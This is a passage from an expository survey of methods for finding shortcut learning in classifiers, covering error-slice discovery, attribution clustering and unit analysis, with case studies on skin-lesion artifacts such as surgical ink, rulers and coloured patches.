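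*Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (Jain, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler model, a linear classifier trained for each class to predict from an image's CLIP vector whether the original classifier will label the image correctly. The resulting direction resembles a CAV for the concept "this classifier fails here", except that it lies in CLIP's space rather than in the original classifier's activations. To score a specific caption with vector $c$, the method subtracts the vector $r$ of a general caption, such as "a photo of a person", and measures how well $(c-r)/\lVert c-r\rVert$ lines up with the direction. Jain and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of old and young faces whose training data contained mostly old men and young women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. However,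 the method finds only one direction per class, so it cannot separate two different reasons for failure within a class.

Both approaches rely on the classifier's mistakes to reveal a shortcut, but a large network may have memorised the images that break the correlation. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a second network with a heavy penalty on large weights, so that it can learn little more than the easy rule. On one dataset, this network's training accuracy was 23 points higher on images that followed the correlation than on images that broke it, compared with a gap of 0.1 points for an ordinary network. FACTS then clusters each class's images into slices using their CLIP vectors and the second network's outputs. The second network makes the slices easier to find, but the errors are no longer the original classifier's. The slices therefore show which correlations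 are in the data without establishing whether the original classifier uses them.

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, use a language model to form the hypotheses. They map the classifier's activations into the shared space, subtract the average for misclassified images from the average for correct ones, and retrieve the captions or radiology sentences closest to this difference. GPT-4o then proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, using these sentences but no images. For each attribute, LADDER collects the images that match it least and checks whether their error rate is at least 10% above that of the class. For X-rays of collapsed lungs, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Because sentences can express relations, LADDER also recovered a planted shortcut that no list of objects would contain, a yellow box to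 the left of a red one.

The methods so far describe whole images, even when the cue occupies a small part of them. *ViG-Bias* (2024) adds attribution maps to Bias-to-Text to direct the captioning model towards the part of the image that influenced the classifier. *RaVL* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) searches among image regions. It examines a vision-language model that has been trained further on a small specialised dataset, where it may have learned, for example, to call anything beside a flower a butterfly. RaVL cuts each image into regions and clusters the regions by their vectors. For each cluster, it calculates the share of misclassified images in which the region that most resembles the wrong label belongs to that cluster. It discards clusters for which this share is below a quarter and ranks the rest by how much accuracy differs between images with and without the cluster's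 feature.

### The winner depends on the benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built the first large test of such methods, with 1,235 settings made from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each setting contains a dataset, a model, and at least one known slice on which the model does badly. The usual measure, precision at 10, is the share of a discovered slice's top ten images that belong to the true slice. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. In photographs where a spurious correlation caused the errors, it ranked the slice's correct name first in 41.0% of settings and among the top ten in 55.4%.

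Yet for this type of slice, a trivial baseline that grouped images only by true and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model. For example, it put all landbirds mistaken for waterbirds in one group. When a single strong shortcut causes the errors, the true and predicted labels alone may identify most of the affected images.

Later comparisons gave very different results for the same methods:

| Benchmark | Tested by | Domino | Failure directions | Newly proposed method |
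|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Yenamandra and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 (FACTS) |
| CelebA | Yenamandra and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 (FACTS) |
| NICO++, three versions | Yenamandra and colleagues | 0.24–0.27 | 0.19 | 0.56–0.62 (FACTS) |
| 654 fine-tuned vision-language models | Varma and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.62 (RaVL) |

Waterbirds and CelebA have only one or two slices to find and no longer distinguish good methods from mediocre ones. NICO++ has six classes of everyday photographs with five unusual backgrounds each, and Domino's precision falls by about three quarters on it. Random selection scored 0.21 on the fine-tuned models, and neither older method did better.

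The last row suits RaVL particularly well because RaVL looks for regions, and the planted cues were regions, either a red rectangle on pictures of digits and clothes or an object in everyday photographs. Its precision was 0.46 in the 171 settings that used everyday photographs and one particular network. That is still a clear success, but it is further from solving the problem than the average suggests.

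Precision at 10 is also a generous measure, because for every true slice the evaluation picks the discovered slice that matches it best. FACTS produces 36 slices per class, and someone who does not know the true slices has to look through them. But Yenamandra and colleagues found that sorting the slices by the classifier's accuracy placed most of the relevant ones near the top.

### Naming coloured patches in skin images

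Mistakes are not the only possible starting point. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, train a vision-language model to describe images in words that tell them apart, without using class labels or a list of concepts. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, writes 16 descriptions of each image. A separate CLIP model, which stays fixed, scores description $c$ of image $x$ against a batch $B$ of images:

$$R(c,x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x/\tau)}{\sum_{x' \in B} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'}/\tau)} .$$

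Here $t_c$ and $v_x$ are the vectors of the text and the image, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the score separates good matches from poor ones. If a description fits $n$ images equally well and the others hardly at all, it scores about $-\log n$, so more specific descriptions score higher. Further training on many pairs of descriptions then makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one in each pair. Xiang and colleagues repeated this for ten rounds on 1,300 nature photographs.

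They then applied the trained model, unchanged, to 29,967 images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose public photographs of skin lesions are the usual test data for dermatology classifiers. Some benign lesions in this set have coloured patches beside them. Nobody gave the model the names of any artifacts, but its descriptions included "orange circular marker", "green circular patch" and "round sticker-like texture".

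The next step did use labels. Xiang and colleagues grouped the concepts into clusters and ranked the clusters by how well they predicted whether an image came from the part of the archive with patches. They kept the top ten clusters and removed the 6,463 training images that matched them strongly. The filter had a precision of 95.5% and a recall of 83.4%. If both figures describe the removed images, about 290 of them had no patch, and about 1,200 images with patches stayed in the training set.

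The experiment used a linear classifier whose inputs were the CLIP similarities between an image and each concept. To test it, the researchers added a coloured patch to images of malignant lesions that it had classified correctly. The patch changed the answer to "benign" in 74.9% of cases before filtering and in 59.9% after filtering and retraining. This improvement is modest, since a patch still turned most correct cancer diagnoses into wrong ones. Some of the remaining errors may come from the roughly 1,200 images that the filter missed, and some from CLIP itself, which the retraining did not change.

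The model described the patches in words, which many systems with a fixed vocabulary could not have done, but these results don't show that it can discover an unknown shortcut. Its descriptions also covered everything else in the images, and the suspicious clusters were identified using the patch labels. Without those labels, a dermatologist would have had to notice that "orange circular marker" is odd, or someone would have had to check which concepts predict "benign" and then decide which of those are medically valid. The before-and-after comparison used the same trained model and concepts throughout, so it measures the benefit of filtering, but not whether the ten rounds of training were necessary to find the patches.

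The training did improve the concepts for recognition. On HAM10000, another collection of skin lesions, a linear classifier reached 79.3% accuracy with the trained model's concepts, compared with 65.3% with the untrained model's. Ten volunteers compared descriptions of 39 images, none of them of skin lesions, and preferred the trained model's in 96.4% of cases. However, they had been instructed to treat any information about the background as low quality. That is sensible for describing objects, but shortcuts are often in the background or the lighting. A model that learns to leave out such photographic details could become worse at reporting shortcuts.

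### The describing model has shortcuts too

CLIP learned from images and captions on the web, and it has spurious associations of its own. When Kim and colleagues used a CLIP model to classify the Waterbirds pictures directly, its worst-group accuracy was 50.3%. Such associations can also confuse the diagnosis. Kim and colleagues found that a CLIP classifier on ImageNet often called ants on flowers bees. They also found pictures labelled "fly" whose captions mentioned a bee, which they took as a sign of wrong labels. That may be correct, but a captioning model with the same association between flowers and bees would also mention a bee in captions for correctly labelled flies. Its agreement with CLIP is therefore weak evidence if both models learned from similar data.

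Eyuboglu and colleagues raise a related worry that biased vectors may make errors on under-represented groups less likely to be found, while a report that shows no errors gives the developer a false sense of security. Using several captioning models offers some protection. Kim and colleagues tried five, and all of them produced the keywords "man", "forest" and "beach", though they differed on more specific ones such as "rainforest". Detecting obvious cues therefore doesn't depend on one captioner, but there may be other cues that all five would miss.

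Some cues are outside the training data of the model that describes the images. The captioner in Bias-to-Text produced phrases such as "broken nose" for chest X-rays, and Kim and colleagues conclude that medical use requires a specialised captioner. For this reason, LADDER uses radiology reports and vision-language models trained on medical images.

Other cues are invisible to people, so captions rarely mention them. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and varied how many of its images received that setting. The more of a class's images received its setting, the more compression interfered with the trained network's object recognition. They also trained CLIP-type models on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photographs. The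 models were more sensitive to camera type when camera settings and topics were more closely linked.

This creates two problems for naming errors. A classifier may fail on images from one camera while the captions mention only what those images show. CLIP's vectors also encode some information about the camera, so a method may group images by camera and then label each group with the nearest available word. Metadata can help when it has been kept. LADDER also gives the language model information such as the patient's age, the X-ray view and the settings stored in the image file, so the model can propose causes that no caption mentions.

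### From a plausible name to a cause

A classifier can do badly on a slice without relying on a shortcut. Jain and colleagues removed most examples of one subclass, such as beavers, from each of twenty broad classes in an image collection. For 80% of the classes, their method's top caption named that subclass. But the classifier failed on beavers because it had seen few of them. Bias-to-Text likewise reports "illustration" as a keyword for an ImageNet classifier tested on drawings. More training examples might help in both cases, but neither the caption nor the keyword identifies a cue that the classifier wrongly relies on.

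Even where a shortcut exists, the best-fitting word may describe something that only occurs alongside it. Among blond people in CelebA, accuracy was 38.2% for the keyword "man" and 27.8% for "player". The lower accuracy for "player" is more likely due to most of the players being men, perhaps with short hair or unusual lighting, than to sport itself. Selecting more images with the word "player" would confirm the low accuracy without showing which of these factors causes it.

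Successful retraining also doesn't confirm that every keyword named a cause of the errors, because the method tolerates useless keywords. When Kim and colleagues retrained the hair-colour classifier to do well on the groups defined by "man", worst-group accuracy rose from 47.7% to 90.4%. When they added the meaningless keyword "face" to define further groups, it was 90.0%.

Researchers can answer these objections by treating each name as a hypothesis and testing it by intervention. They make counterfactual images, copies with one feature changed and the rest kept as constant as possible, and count how often the prediction changes. Adding the feature to correctly classified images tests whether it can cause the error, and removing it from misclassified images tests whether the error depends on it. A neutral edit of the same size serves as a control, because any pasted object may disturb a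 classifier. Inserting patches into images of malignant lesions tests whether patches can cause errors, and it gives much stronger evidence than counting how often patches appear in images of benign lesions.

Jain and colleagues came close to such a test with generated images. They had used their method to identify white cats on grass as difficult for a small image classifier. They then used an image generator to turn the failure direction itself into pictures. The classifier did worse on pictures generated towards the "hard" side and better on those towards the "easy" side. This is evidence that the direction as a whole tracks the classifier's errors, but it does not show whether the white fur or the grass was responsible, and the generator may have changed other things as well.

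Some hypotheses about why a classifier fails cannot be tested by editing images. Jain and colleagues examined a chest X-ray classifier's errors on patients without fluid around the lungs. Images taken from front to back made up 38.2% of this class but 55.4% of the errors. Radiographers take X-rays this way when a patient is too ill to stand, and the images tend to be less clear. A researcher can blur or darken an X-ray to test the effect of image quality, but separating the effect of position from that of illness would require X-rays of comparable patients taken both ways.

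## Can a shortcut be found that no one has listed in advance?

A TCAV score can show that a network relies on rulers only if someone has thought of rulers and collected pictures of them. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) raises this objection to all tests that measure the effect of features chosen beforehand. Searching a classifier's errors doesn't require a list of features, but it works only if the shortcut gives the wrong answer on some of the available images. Attribution maps require neither a list nor errors, but nobody can study a million of them. Several methods therefore automatically group the maps, or the network's internal units, so that a person only has to inspect the groups that stand out.

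### Sorting attribution maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues used such a method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), on the classifier that recognised horses by a source tag. They computed an attribution map for every horse picture, shrank the maps to 20 × 20 squares, and linked each map to the ones most like it. In the resulting graph, $w_{ij}$ is 1 if map $i$ or map $j$ is among the other's nearest neighbours, and 0 otherwise.

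The next step, the spectral embedding, turns this graph into coordinates. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each map's number of links, and let $L = D - W$. For any numbers $f_i$ assigned to the maps,

$$f^\top L f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(f_i - f_j)^2 .$$

This sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers. The eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues are the assignments that make it smallest, so maps with similar entries in these eigenvectors belong together. The eigenvalues also indicate how many groups there are. If six maps form two triangles with no link between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero before the jump for each group. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so the smallest eigenvalues are only close to zero, but the jump is often still visible. An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns each map to a group,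 and a person looks at examples from each group.

For the horse classifier, this produced four groups. The relevance was on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two it was on the source tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, they got groups with similar scenes and colours, and the tag did not stand out. The deep network's maps for the same pictures formed a single group.

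The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at maps by hand, so this result confirms that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut. Their aeroplane result is better evidence of discovery. The deep network needed square inputs, so the preparation software padded wide photographs above and below by repeating their edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this usually produced smooth blue strips. SpRAy separated out a small group of aeroplane pictures whose relevance lay on these strips. The researchers had missed this pattern when they inspected maps for all 20 classes. They then tried other kinds of padding. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score most and plain sky blue least, which confirmed that the network used the strips, though it did not depend mainly on them.

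### A thousand classes

A person can compare twenty classes by eye, but 32 groups in each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would mean inspecting 32,000 groups. Anders and colleagues therefore rank the classes by a separability score, which is high when a class's groups lie far apart compared with the spread inside each group. They average the score over several clusterings because nobody knows the right number of groups in advance.

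The class "laptop" scored highest because it contains a large group of almost identical pictures. Other high-scoring groups revealed a watermark on garbage trucks, Chinese characters printed across cartons, and mannequin heads above stoles. To check the ranking, the researchers judged 103 classes by hand: the 20 highest-scoring, the 20 lowest-scoring, and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a suspicious cue. In the other two sets, the score was hardly informative. Even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained such cues, so a low score doesn't prove that a class is free of shortcuts.

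An experiment with handwritten digits shows both kinds of error. Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, colouring a fifth of the examples of a single digit for each. They then coloured every test digit to see which networks relied on the colour. The network trained with coloured eights often misclassified other coloured digits as eights, yet its separability score was close to zero. The network trained with coloured ones had a high score but was less easily misled by the colour than the other high-scoring networks.

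Another of their experiments suggests why searching for unusual activations isn't enough. They put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a collection of tiny photographs, and scored each picture by how far its activations lay from the class average along the direction of greatest variation. The scores identified the patched pictures hardly better than chance. When they instead put the patch on pictures of all kinds and relabelled them "aeroplane", the scores separated them perfectly. An aeroplane with a patch still has all the usual features of an aeroplane, so its activations look normal, whereas a frog labelled as an aeroplane is an obvious outlier.

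### Cues that move

Clustering maps of the input works best when the cue stays in one place. Suppose a network relies equally on a ruler along the left edge of one photograph and a ruler along the right edge of another. The two maps share no highlighted pixels, so SpRAy treats them as unrelated. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason SpRAy may miss artifacts whose shape and position vary.

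One solution is to cluster the relevance that reaches a hidden layer, which layer-wise relevance propagation computes anyway on its way back to the pixels. If one unit responds to rulers anywhere in the picture, it receives relevance in both photographs. Pahde and colleagues keep only the highest relevance each unit receives at any position:

$$r_c(x) = \max_{h,w} R_{c,h,w}(x) ,$$

where $c$ numbers the units and $h$ and $w$ give the position. The vectors $r(x)$ for the two ruler pictures can then be close together. In a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, pictures with rulers formed a clear group in this representation but were scattered when the researchers clustered the input maps. The disadvantage is that pooling discards positions, so it could hide a shortcut that consists of the position itself, like the corners in which the stars and moons appeared.

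The best layer varies with the cue. Anders and colleagues found that "laptop" and "mountain bike" separated best at the input, where the suspicious cues were a repeated product picture and a grey border with a watermark. "Swimming trunks" separated best at an intermediate layer. The two most distinctive groups there showed ordinary pictures of swimming trunks, and only the third showed the suspicious cue, men's bare upper bodies, so someone who examined just the top group would have missed it.

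Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggles with complex features and with groups of very unequal size, even when it uses hidden layers. These weaknesses matter when researchers use its groups as labels for a correction.

### Looking for odd units

DORA, a method by Bykov and colleagues, looks for unusual units in a network rather than unusual images. A network trained to diagnose skin lesions, for example, should have many units for colours, borders and textures, so a few units for rulers might stand out.

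For each unit, DORA first collects inputs that activate it strongly. These can be real images or synthetic ones that an algorithm has adjusted to raise the unit's activation. With real images, Bykov and colleagues split the dataset into blocks and take the image from each block that activates the unit most, because the single top image in the whole dataset can be misleading. For example, the images that most strongly activated one network's output for "Siberian husky" showed several dogs together and belonged to the class "dogsled". Synthetic images can be made without access to the training data.

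DORA then measures how strongly all the other units respond to these inputs. Each unit gets a list of these responses, and two units are close if their lists are similar. A plot of the distances shows which units lie apart from the rest, and a person looks at the images that activate those units. Bykov and colleagues report that outlying units in popular image classifiers often corresponded to undesired cues.

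Pahde and colleagues also compare units by how the network uses them. They record each unit's relevance for every image as a column of numbers, and treat two units as similar if their columns point in similar directions. Two units that respond to different parts of a band-aid would count as similar, because the network uses them for the same images. On the melanoma network, both this method and DORA found units that respond to rulers. DORA also found units for white hair, and the comparison by relevance found units for a bluish tint.

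Such a group forms only if several units represent the cue. Very large networks usually have this redundancy, but a single unit that responds to both rulers and something else would be harder to interpret.

### When the shortcut is the normal case

Both kinds of search assume that a shortcut looks unusual. If nine in ten images of a disease carry a timestamp and the network relies on it, using the timestamp is normal for that class, and the images without it are the outliers. Pahde and colleagues had this problem when they added timestamps to endoscopy images and static noise to heart recordings. These cues were so dominant that the units encoding them did not clearly stand out.

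Prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX, avoid the assumption by describing the usual ways in which a network reaches a decision. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced the method, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the pooled relevance vectors of one class:

$$p(r) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(r;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k) .$$

Each component $k$ represents one strategy, $\pi_k$ is its share of the images, and its centre $\mu_k$ is the prototype. The prototype lists how much each unit usually contributes, so a person can look at the most important units and at images close to the centre. In the timestamp example, the largest component's prototype would have high relevance for the timestamp units. The model can also be used to find unusual decisions, because an image far from every centre has a low $p(r)$.

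In Pahde and colleagues' experiments, PCX helped find the noise in heart recordings and a brightness change in chest X-rays, which the plot of units did not show clearly. Every artifact they considered showed up with at least one method. But they knew what they were looking for, and someone who didn't would have to run several methods and inspect all the results.

### Candidates from a dictionary

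Sparse autoencoders offer a different set of candidates, since they can give separate dictionary entries to cues that share a unit. In the last layer before the class scores, the entries $d_j$ and their coefficients $s_j(x)$ also split the score. If class $k$ has weights $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, then

$$h_k(x) \approx b_k + \sum_j s_j(x)\,(w_k \cdot d_j) .$$

Each term is one entry's contribution to the class, so researchers can rank the entries by their average contribution and look at the images with the highest $s_j$. The ImageNet labelling studies used the same procedure for units.

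The approach has two likely blind spots. An autoencoder is trained to keep average reconstruction error small, so a faint or rare cue may not get its own entry. And if the approximation leaves out part of the activations, no entry can represent a shortcut that depends on that part. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a lightweight framework for cases where retraining a model or labelling more data is impractical. Weak supervision usually still requires some partial or rough labels.

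Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, combine an unsupervised search for shortcuts with a correction. They report that their framework significantly raised both worst-group and average accuracy on several datasets, with little human annotation, and that experts found the detected shortcuts meaningful. The framework runs on consumer hardware.

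In Kuhn and colleagues' test on skin images, the search for a shortcut was unsupervised, but proving that it had found the right one required knowing the shortcut in advance. To measure accuracy on the worst group, they cut coloured patches out of unused training images and pasted them onto photographs of malignant tumours, varying the size, colour and position. They could do this only because earlier work had already identified the patches as a shortcut. A gain in worst-group accuracy is still good evidence that the search found the right cue, since correcting for an irrelevant cue would be unlikely to produce such a gain.

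### Five planted sounds

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, combined attribution with automatic description and tested the procedure on known correlations. They trained classifiers to distinguish applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each class, they trained one classifier on recordings in which the same additional sound always accompanied the class, such as laughter with applause, and another on recordings without that sound.

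To explain a decision, the researchers divided the recording into segments of a tenth of a second, masked different combinations of segments, and fitted a simpler model to predict the classifier's output from the masks. They kept the most important tenth of the recording and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described what remained. For each of the six, a language model extracted five recurring concepts from the descriptions of 30 recordings per class. The researchers kept the concepts that were extracted for at least three of the six models.

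The table shows recall, averaged over the target class and the other four classes taken together. The last column gives the concept closest to the planted sound and the number of describing models that agreed on it.

| Class and planted sound | Trained without the sound: tested without / with it | Trained with the sound: tested without / with it | Closest concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.899 / 0.801 | 0.868 / 0.943 | "Laughter" (5) |
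| Car, male speech | 0.807 / 0.813 | 0.767 / 0.897 | "Male Speech" (5) |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.829 / 0.829 | 0.579 / 0.847 | "Speaking" (4) |
| Bird, wind | 0.762 / 0.845 | 0.713 / 0.889 | "Continuous Sound" (3) |
| Dog, clock | 0.856 / 0.821 | 0.797 / 0.791 | none |

Four of the five classifiers trained with a planted sound did significantly worse without it, so Bolaños and colleagues count those four as having learned the shortcut. The procedure clearly identified three of the four sounds. For the bird classifier it produced only "Continuous Sound", though a person could listen to the recordings and recognise the wind. It did not report a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

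The bird result is also the least certain case of shortcut learning. Recall was 18 points higher with wind for the classifier trained on windy recordings, but also 8 points higher for the classifier trained without wind. Some of the 18-point difference may exist because the windy recordings are easier for other reasons. This doubt doesn't apply to liquids, because the classifier trained without speech did equally well on both sets.

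Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms for the classifiers without a shortcut, which is correct if only the planted sounds are counted. The procedure also produced "Explosion", "Beep" and "Crowd Noise" for the applause classifier trained without laughter, and "Sneezing" for the dog classifier trained with clocks. The researchers attribute "Explosion" to the describing models mishearing dense applause, and "Beep" to music that the silencing had cut off. Crowd noise was present in the data, as 21 of the 30 applause recordings had labels for crowd sounds. Someone who did not know which sounds had been planted would have to check all four.

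Because the procedure selects moments, it also cannot separate sounds that occur together. If people laugh while others clap, the describing models will report laughter in the important segments even if the classifier used only the clapping. The absence of "Laughter" from the results for the other applause classifier does not rule this out, because its recordings contained no laughter. A better check would be to apply the procedure to that classifier on recordings with laughter. The concepts suggest what to test, but in this experiment the drop in recall is stronger evidence that the classifiers used the planted sounds.

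Requiring three of the six models to agree removed some mistakes, but it also removed a correct answer. Only Audio Flamingo Next named wind for the bird classifier.

### A cue that people cannot see

People can listen for wind, but they can't recognise some other cues, such as the traces that compression leaves in an image. Stojnić and colleagues showed in experiments with compression settings that networks can learn such cues. They also measured how much networks encode and use the traces in ordinary photographs.

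To test whether a network encoded the compression setting, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the network's activations. To test whether compression influenced classification, they classified each test picture according to the pictures with the most similar activations. In one version, only the pictures of the correct class had the same compression as the test picture. In the other, the pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's compression. If compression had no influence, accuracy would be the same in both versions, so the difference in accuracy measures its influence.

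Networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, encoded compression more strongly and were more influenced by it than networks trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Compression is also more closely linked to class in ImageNet-21k (0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the 1,000-class version (0.047), although both links are weak. Similar links exist between subjects and camera settings. In a large collection of captioned web photographs, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of weddings differ from pictures of eyewear in aperture.

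Comparing layers helps explain how such a trace becomes a shortcut. In an ordinary network, information about compression was strongest in the middle layers and then declined. When the researchers tied compression closely to the class, the information kept growing towards the output. That network was also better at predicting how an image had been resized, although resizing was not part of the planted correlation.

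Attribution maps help little here, as with a brightness shift between scanners. SpRAy applied at a hidden layer might group images by camera or compression, but the person inspecting the group would see only ordinary photographs. To find the cause, someone has to suspect the recording process, compare the metadata, and save the same images with different settings to see whether the predictions change.

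Prevention is easier here because it does not require knowing the exact trace. When Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on images with random colour changes, blurring and greyscale conversion, it became much less sensitive to both compression and camera type.

### Wrong or merely rare

All these searches produce candidates, and a person has to decide which of them are shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour in a medical network may be clinically valid but rarely needed. For example, the units for a bluish tint might respond to a colour cast from the camera, or to the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for as a sign of melanoma. A group's position in a plot doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone who knows the disease has to look at the images.

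Establishing whether the network uses a candidate shortcut also requires care. After SpRAy had identified hurdles as a possible shortcut, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared horse pictures with and without them. Both the older classifier and the deep network recognised horses more reliably when there was a hurdle, which suggested that both relied on it. The attribution maps supported this only for the older classifier. For the deep network, the maps highlighted the horse and rider. Photographers often capture them from the front in mid-jump, so the pose probably explained the network's better results.

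Even for the older classifier, whether the hurdle counts as a shortcut depends on the classifier's purpose. Hurdles are useful evidence for sorting photographs from riding competitions, but a classifier that relies on them may fail to recognise a horse in a field.

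## What do skin-lesion classifiers rely on besides the lesion?

A pen mark beside a mole is more clearly a shortcut than a hurdle beside a horse, because ink is not a symptom of any disease. The mark may still predict the diagnosis, since doctors often mark the lesions that worry them. But a classifier that relies on the mark depends on a doctor's earlier suspicion, which is no help to a patient no doctor has examined.

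Researchers have mostly used dermoscopic images to test whether classifiers rely on cues other than the lesion. Doctors take these images through a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. The classifiers usually have to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions such as moles.

### Surgical ink

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, each with and without markings in gentian violet, a surgical dye, so that every lesion served as its own comparison.

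The network's specificity, the share of benign lesions it correctly called benign, fell from 84.1% without ink to 45.8% with it. False alarms among the 107 moles rose from 17 to 58. The ink raised the scores of melanomas too, so the network detected all 23 of them with ink and 22 without it.

The AUC, here the probability that a random melanoma scores higher than a random mole, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922. When all the scores rise, the lesions stay in mostly the same order, so a developer who looked only at AUC would have missed most of the loss in performance.

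When Winkler and colleagues cropped the marked photographs to the lesion, the false alarms dropped to 3, well below the 17 for unmarked skin. Cropping removes everything around the lesion, not just the ink, and makes the lesion larger in the picture, so it isn't clear which change helped. They suggest that the network learned to associate markings with melanoma because markings were more common in its training images of melanoma. The experiment shows that the ink affects the network's classifications, but it doesn't confirm this explanation.

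### Rulers, patches and band-aids

In the best-known story in this field, a network meant to recognise skin cancer became a "ruler detector" because doctors had photographed cancerous lesions next to rulers. The story probably goes back to a Stanford system trained on 129,000 images, which the dermatologist Roberto Novoa described to The Daily Beast. A likely written source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (2018), a short article by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues from the Stanford group.

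People usually tell the ruler story without giving a figure for how often a ruler changed a diagnosis. "Ruler detector" is also too strong a description, because a ruler can raise a network's cancer score even when the decision depends mostly on the lesion.

Physician's Weekly describes a controlled test in which researchers digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to images of 130 lesions with known diagnoses, then ran the images through Moleanalyzer-pro, a commercial classifier.

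Coloured patches and band-aids instead push classifiers towards a benign diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues explain that band-aids in dermoscopic collections appear mostly beside benign lesions, so networks learn to treat them as evidence against cancer. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm, because it can leave a melanoma untreated rather than lead to an unnecessary biopsy. When Xiang and colleagues pasted patches into images, most correct cancer diagnoses changed to benign, though only in a simple research classifier built on CLIP.

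### Hair, dark corners and other traces

In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) hand-labelled 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, which dermatologists use for teaching, to find out how common such artifacts are. They recorded rulers, ink, patches, hair, dark corners, and the borders and bubbles of the gel used in dermoscopy.

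None of the seven artifacts correlated more than modestly with malignancy. The collections also differ in which artifacts they contain. The Atlas has no patches, so a classifier that relies on patches could still pass a test on it.

Networks can easily learn to detect artifacts in skin-lesion images. When Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate network to detect each artifact, the AUC on ISIC images was 98.2% for rulers, 95.6% for dark corners and 94.0% for hair. Even when a black box covered 90% of the image, the AUC for dark corners was 80.7%. However, a network trained for diagnosis does not necessarily use these artifacts.

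To see what a diagnostic network responds to, researchers chose images with an obvious artifact and found the images with the most similar activations. The network grouped images by oval outlines rather than by dark corners or ink. Such outlines can come from dark corners, gel bubbles, ink or the border of a large lesion. The categories a network has learned may therefore differ from the ones people label, so a test for "dark corners" could give a confusing result.

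### Diagnosis without the lesion

An earlier experiment suggests that the surroundings of a lesion contain more information about the diagnosis than the modest correlations for each artifact would imply. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, removed the lesion from images in stages and trained a new network at each stage. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a black box, and finally enlarged the box to about 70% of the image so that its size no longer indicated the size of most lesions.

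In 2020 Bissoto and colleagues repeated the experiment with the surroundings removed as well. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with that pixel's average over the training set. The table shows the AUC for separating malignant from benign lesions, where 50% is chance.

| What happened to the lesion | ISIC, real surroundings | ISIC, averaged surroundings | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, real surroundings |
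|---|---|---|---|
| Left intact | 86.3% | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Blacked out, outline visible | 77.3% | 72.7% | 72.3% |
| Covered by a box | 77.1% | 67.0% | 71.3% |
| Covered by a large box | 71.1% | 59.8% | 71.5% |

With the large box and real surroundings, the AUC was still 71.1%. The 2019 paper compares this with 67% for 157 German dermatologists. The comparison is weak because the dermatologists had judged 100 other images in an online questionnaire and had not practised on thousands of labelled pictures from the same archive.

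Some of the remaining accuracy comes from the size and position of the box. With both the lesion and its surroundings removed, almost nothing else is left in the image, yet the AUC was 67.0% with the fitted box and 59.8% with the large one. The large box still varied, because very large lesions needed a larger one and lesions near the edge moved it off centre. Lesion size is a valid sign of melanoma, though photographers do not keep the scale consistent. The contribution of the surroundings is therefore better measured by the rise from 59.8% to 71.1% than by the rise from 50%.

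Each network in the table learned from altered pictures. The results show that the collections contain spurious correlations strong enough for a network to use, but a network trained on intact pictures may not rely on them as much. In the top row, which bears more directly on that question, removing the surroundings while leaving the lesion intact lowered performance by 4.8 points, so most of the performance did not require the surroundings. Some of that drop may also reflect the loss of legitimate information, because the skin around a lesion can help with diagnosis.

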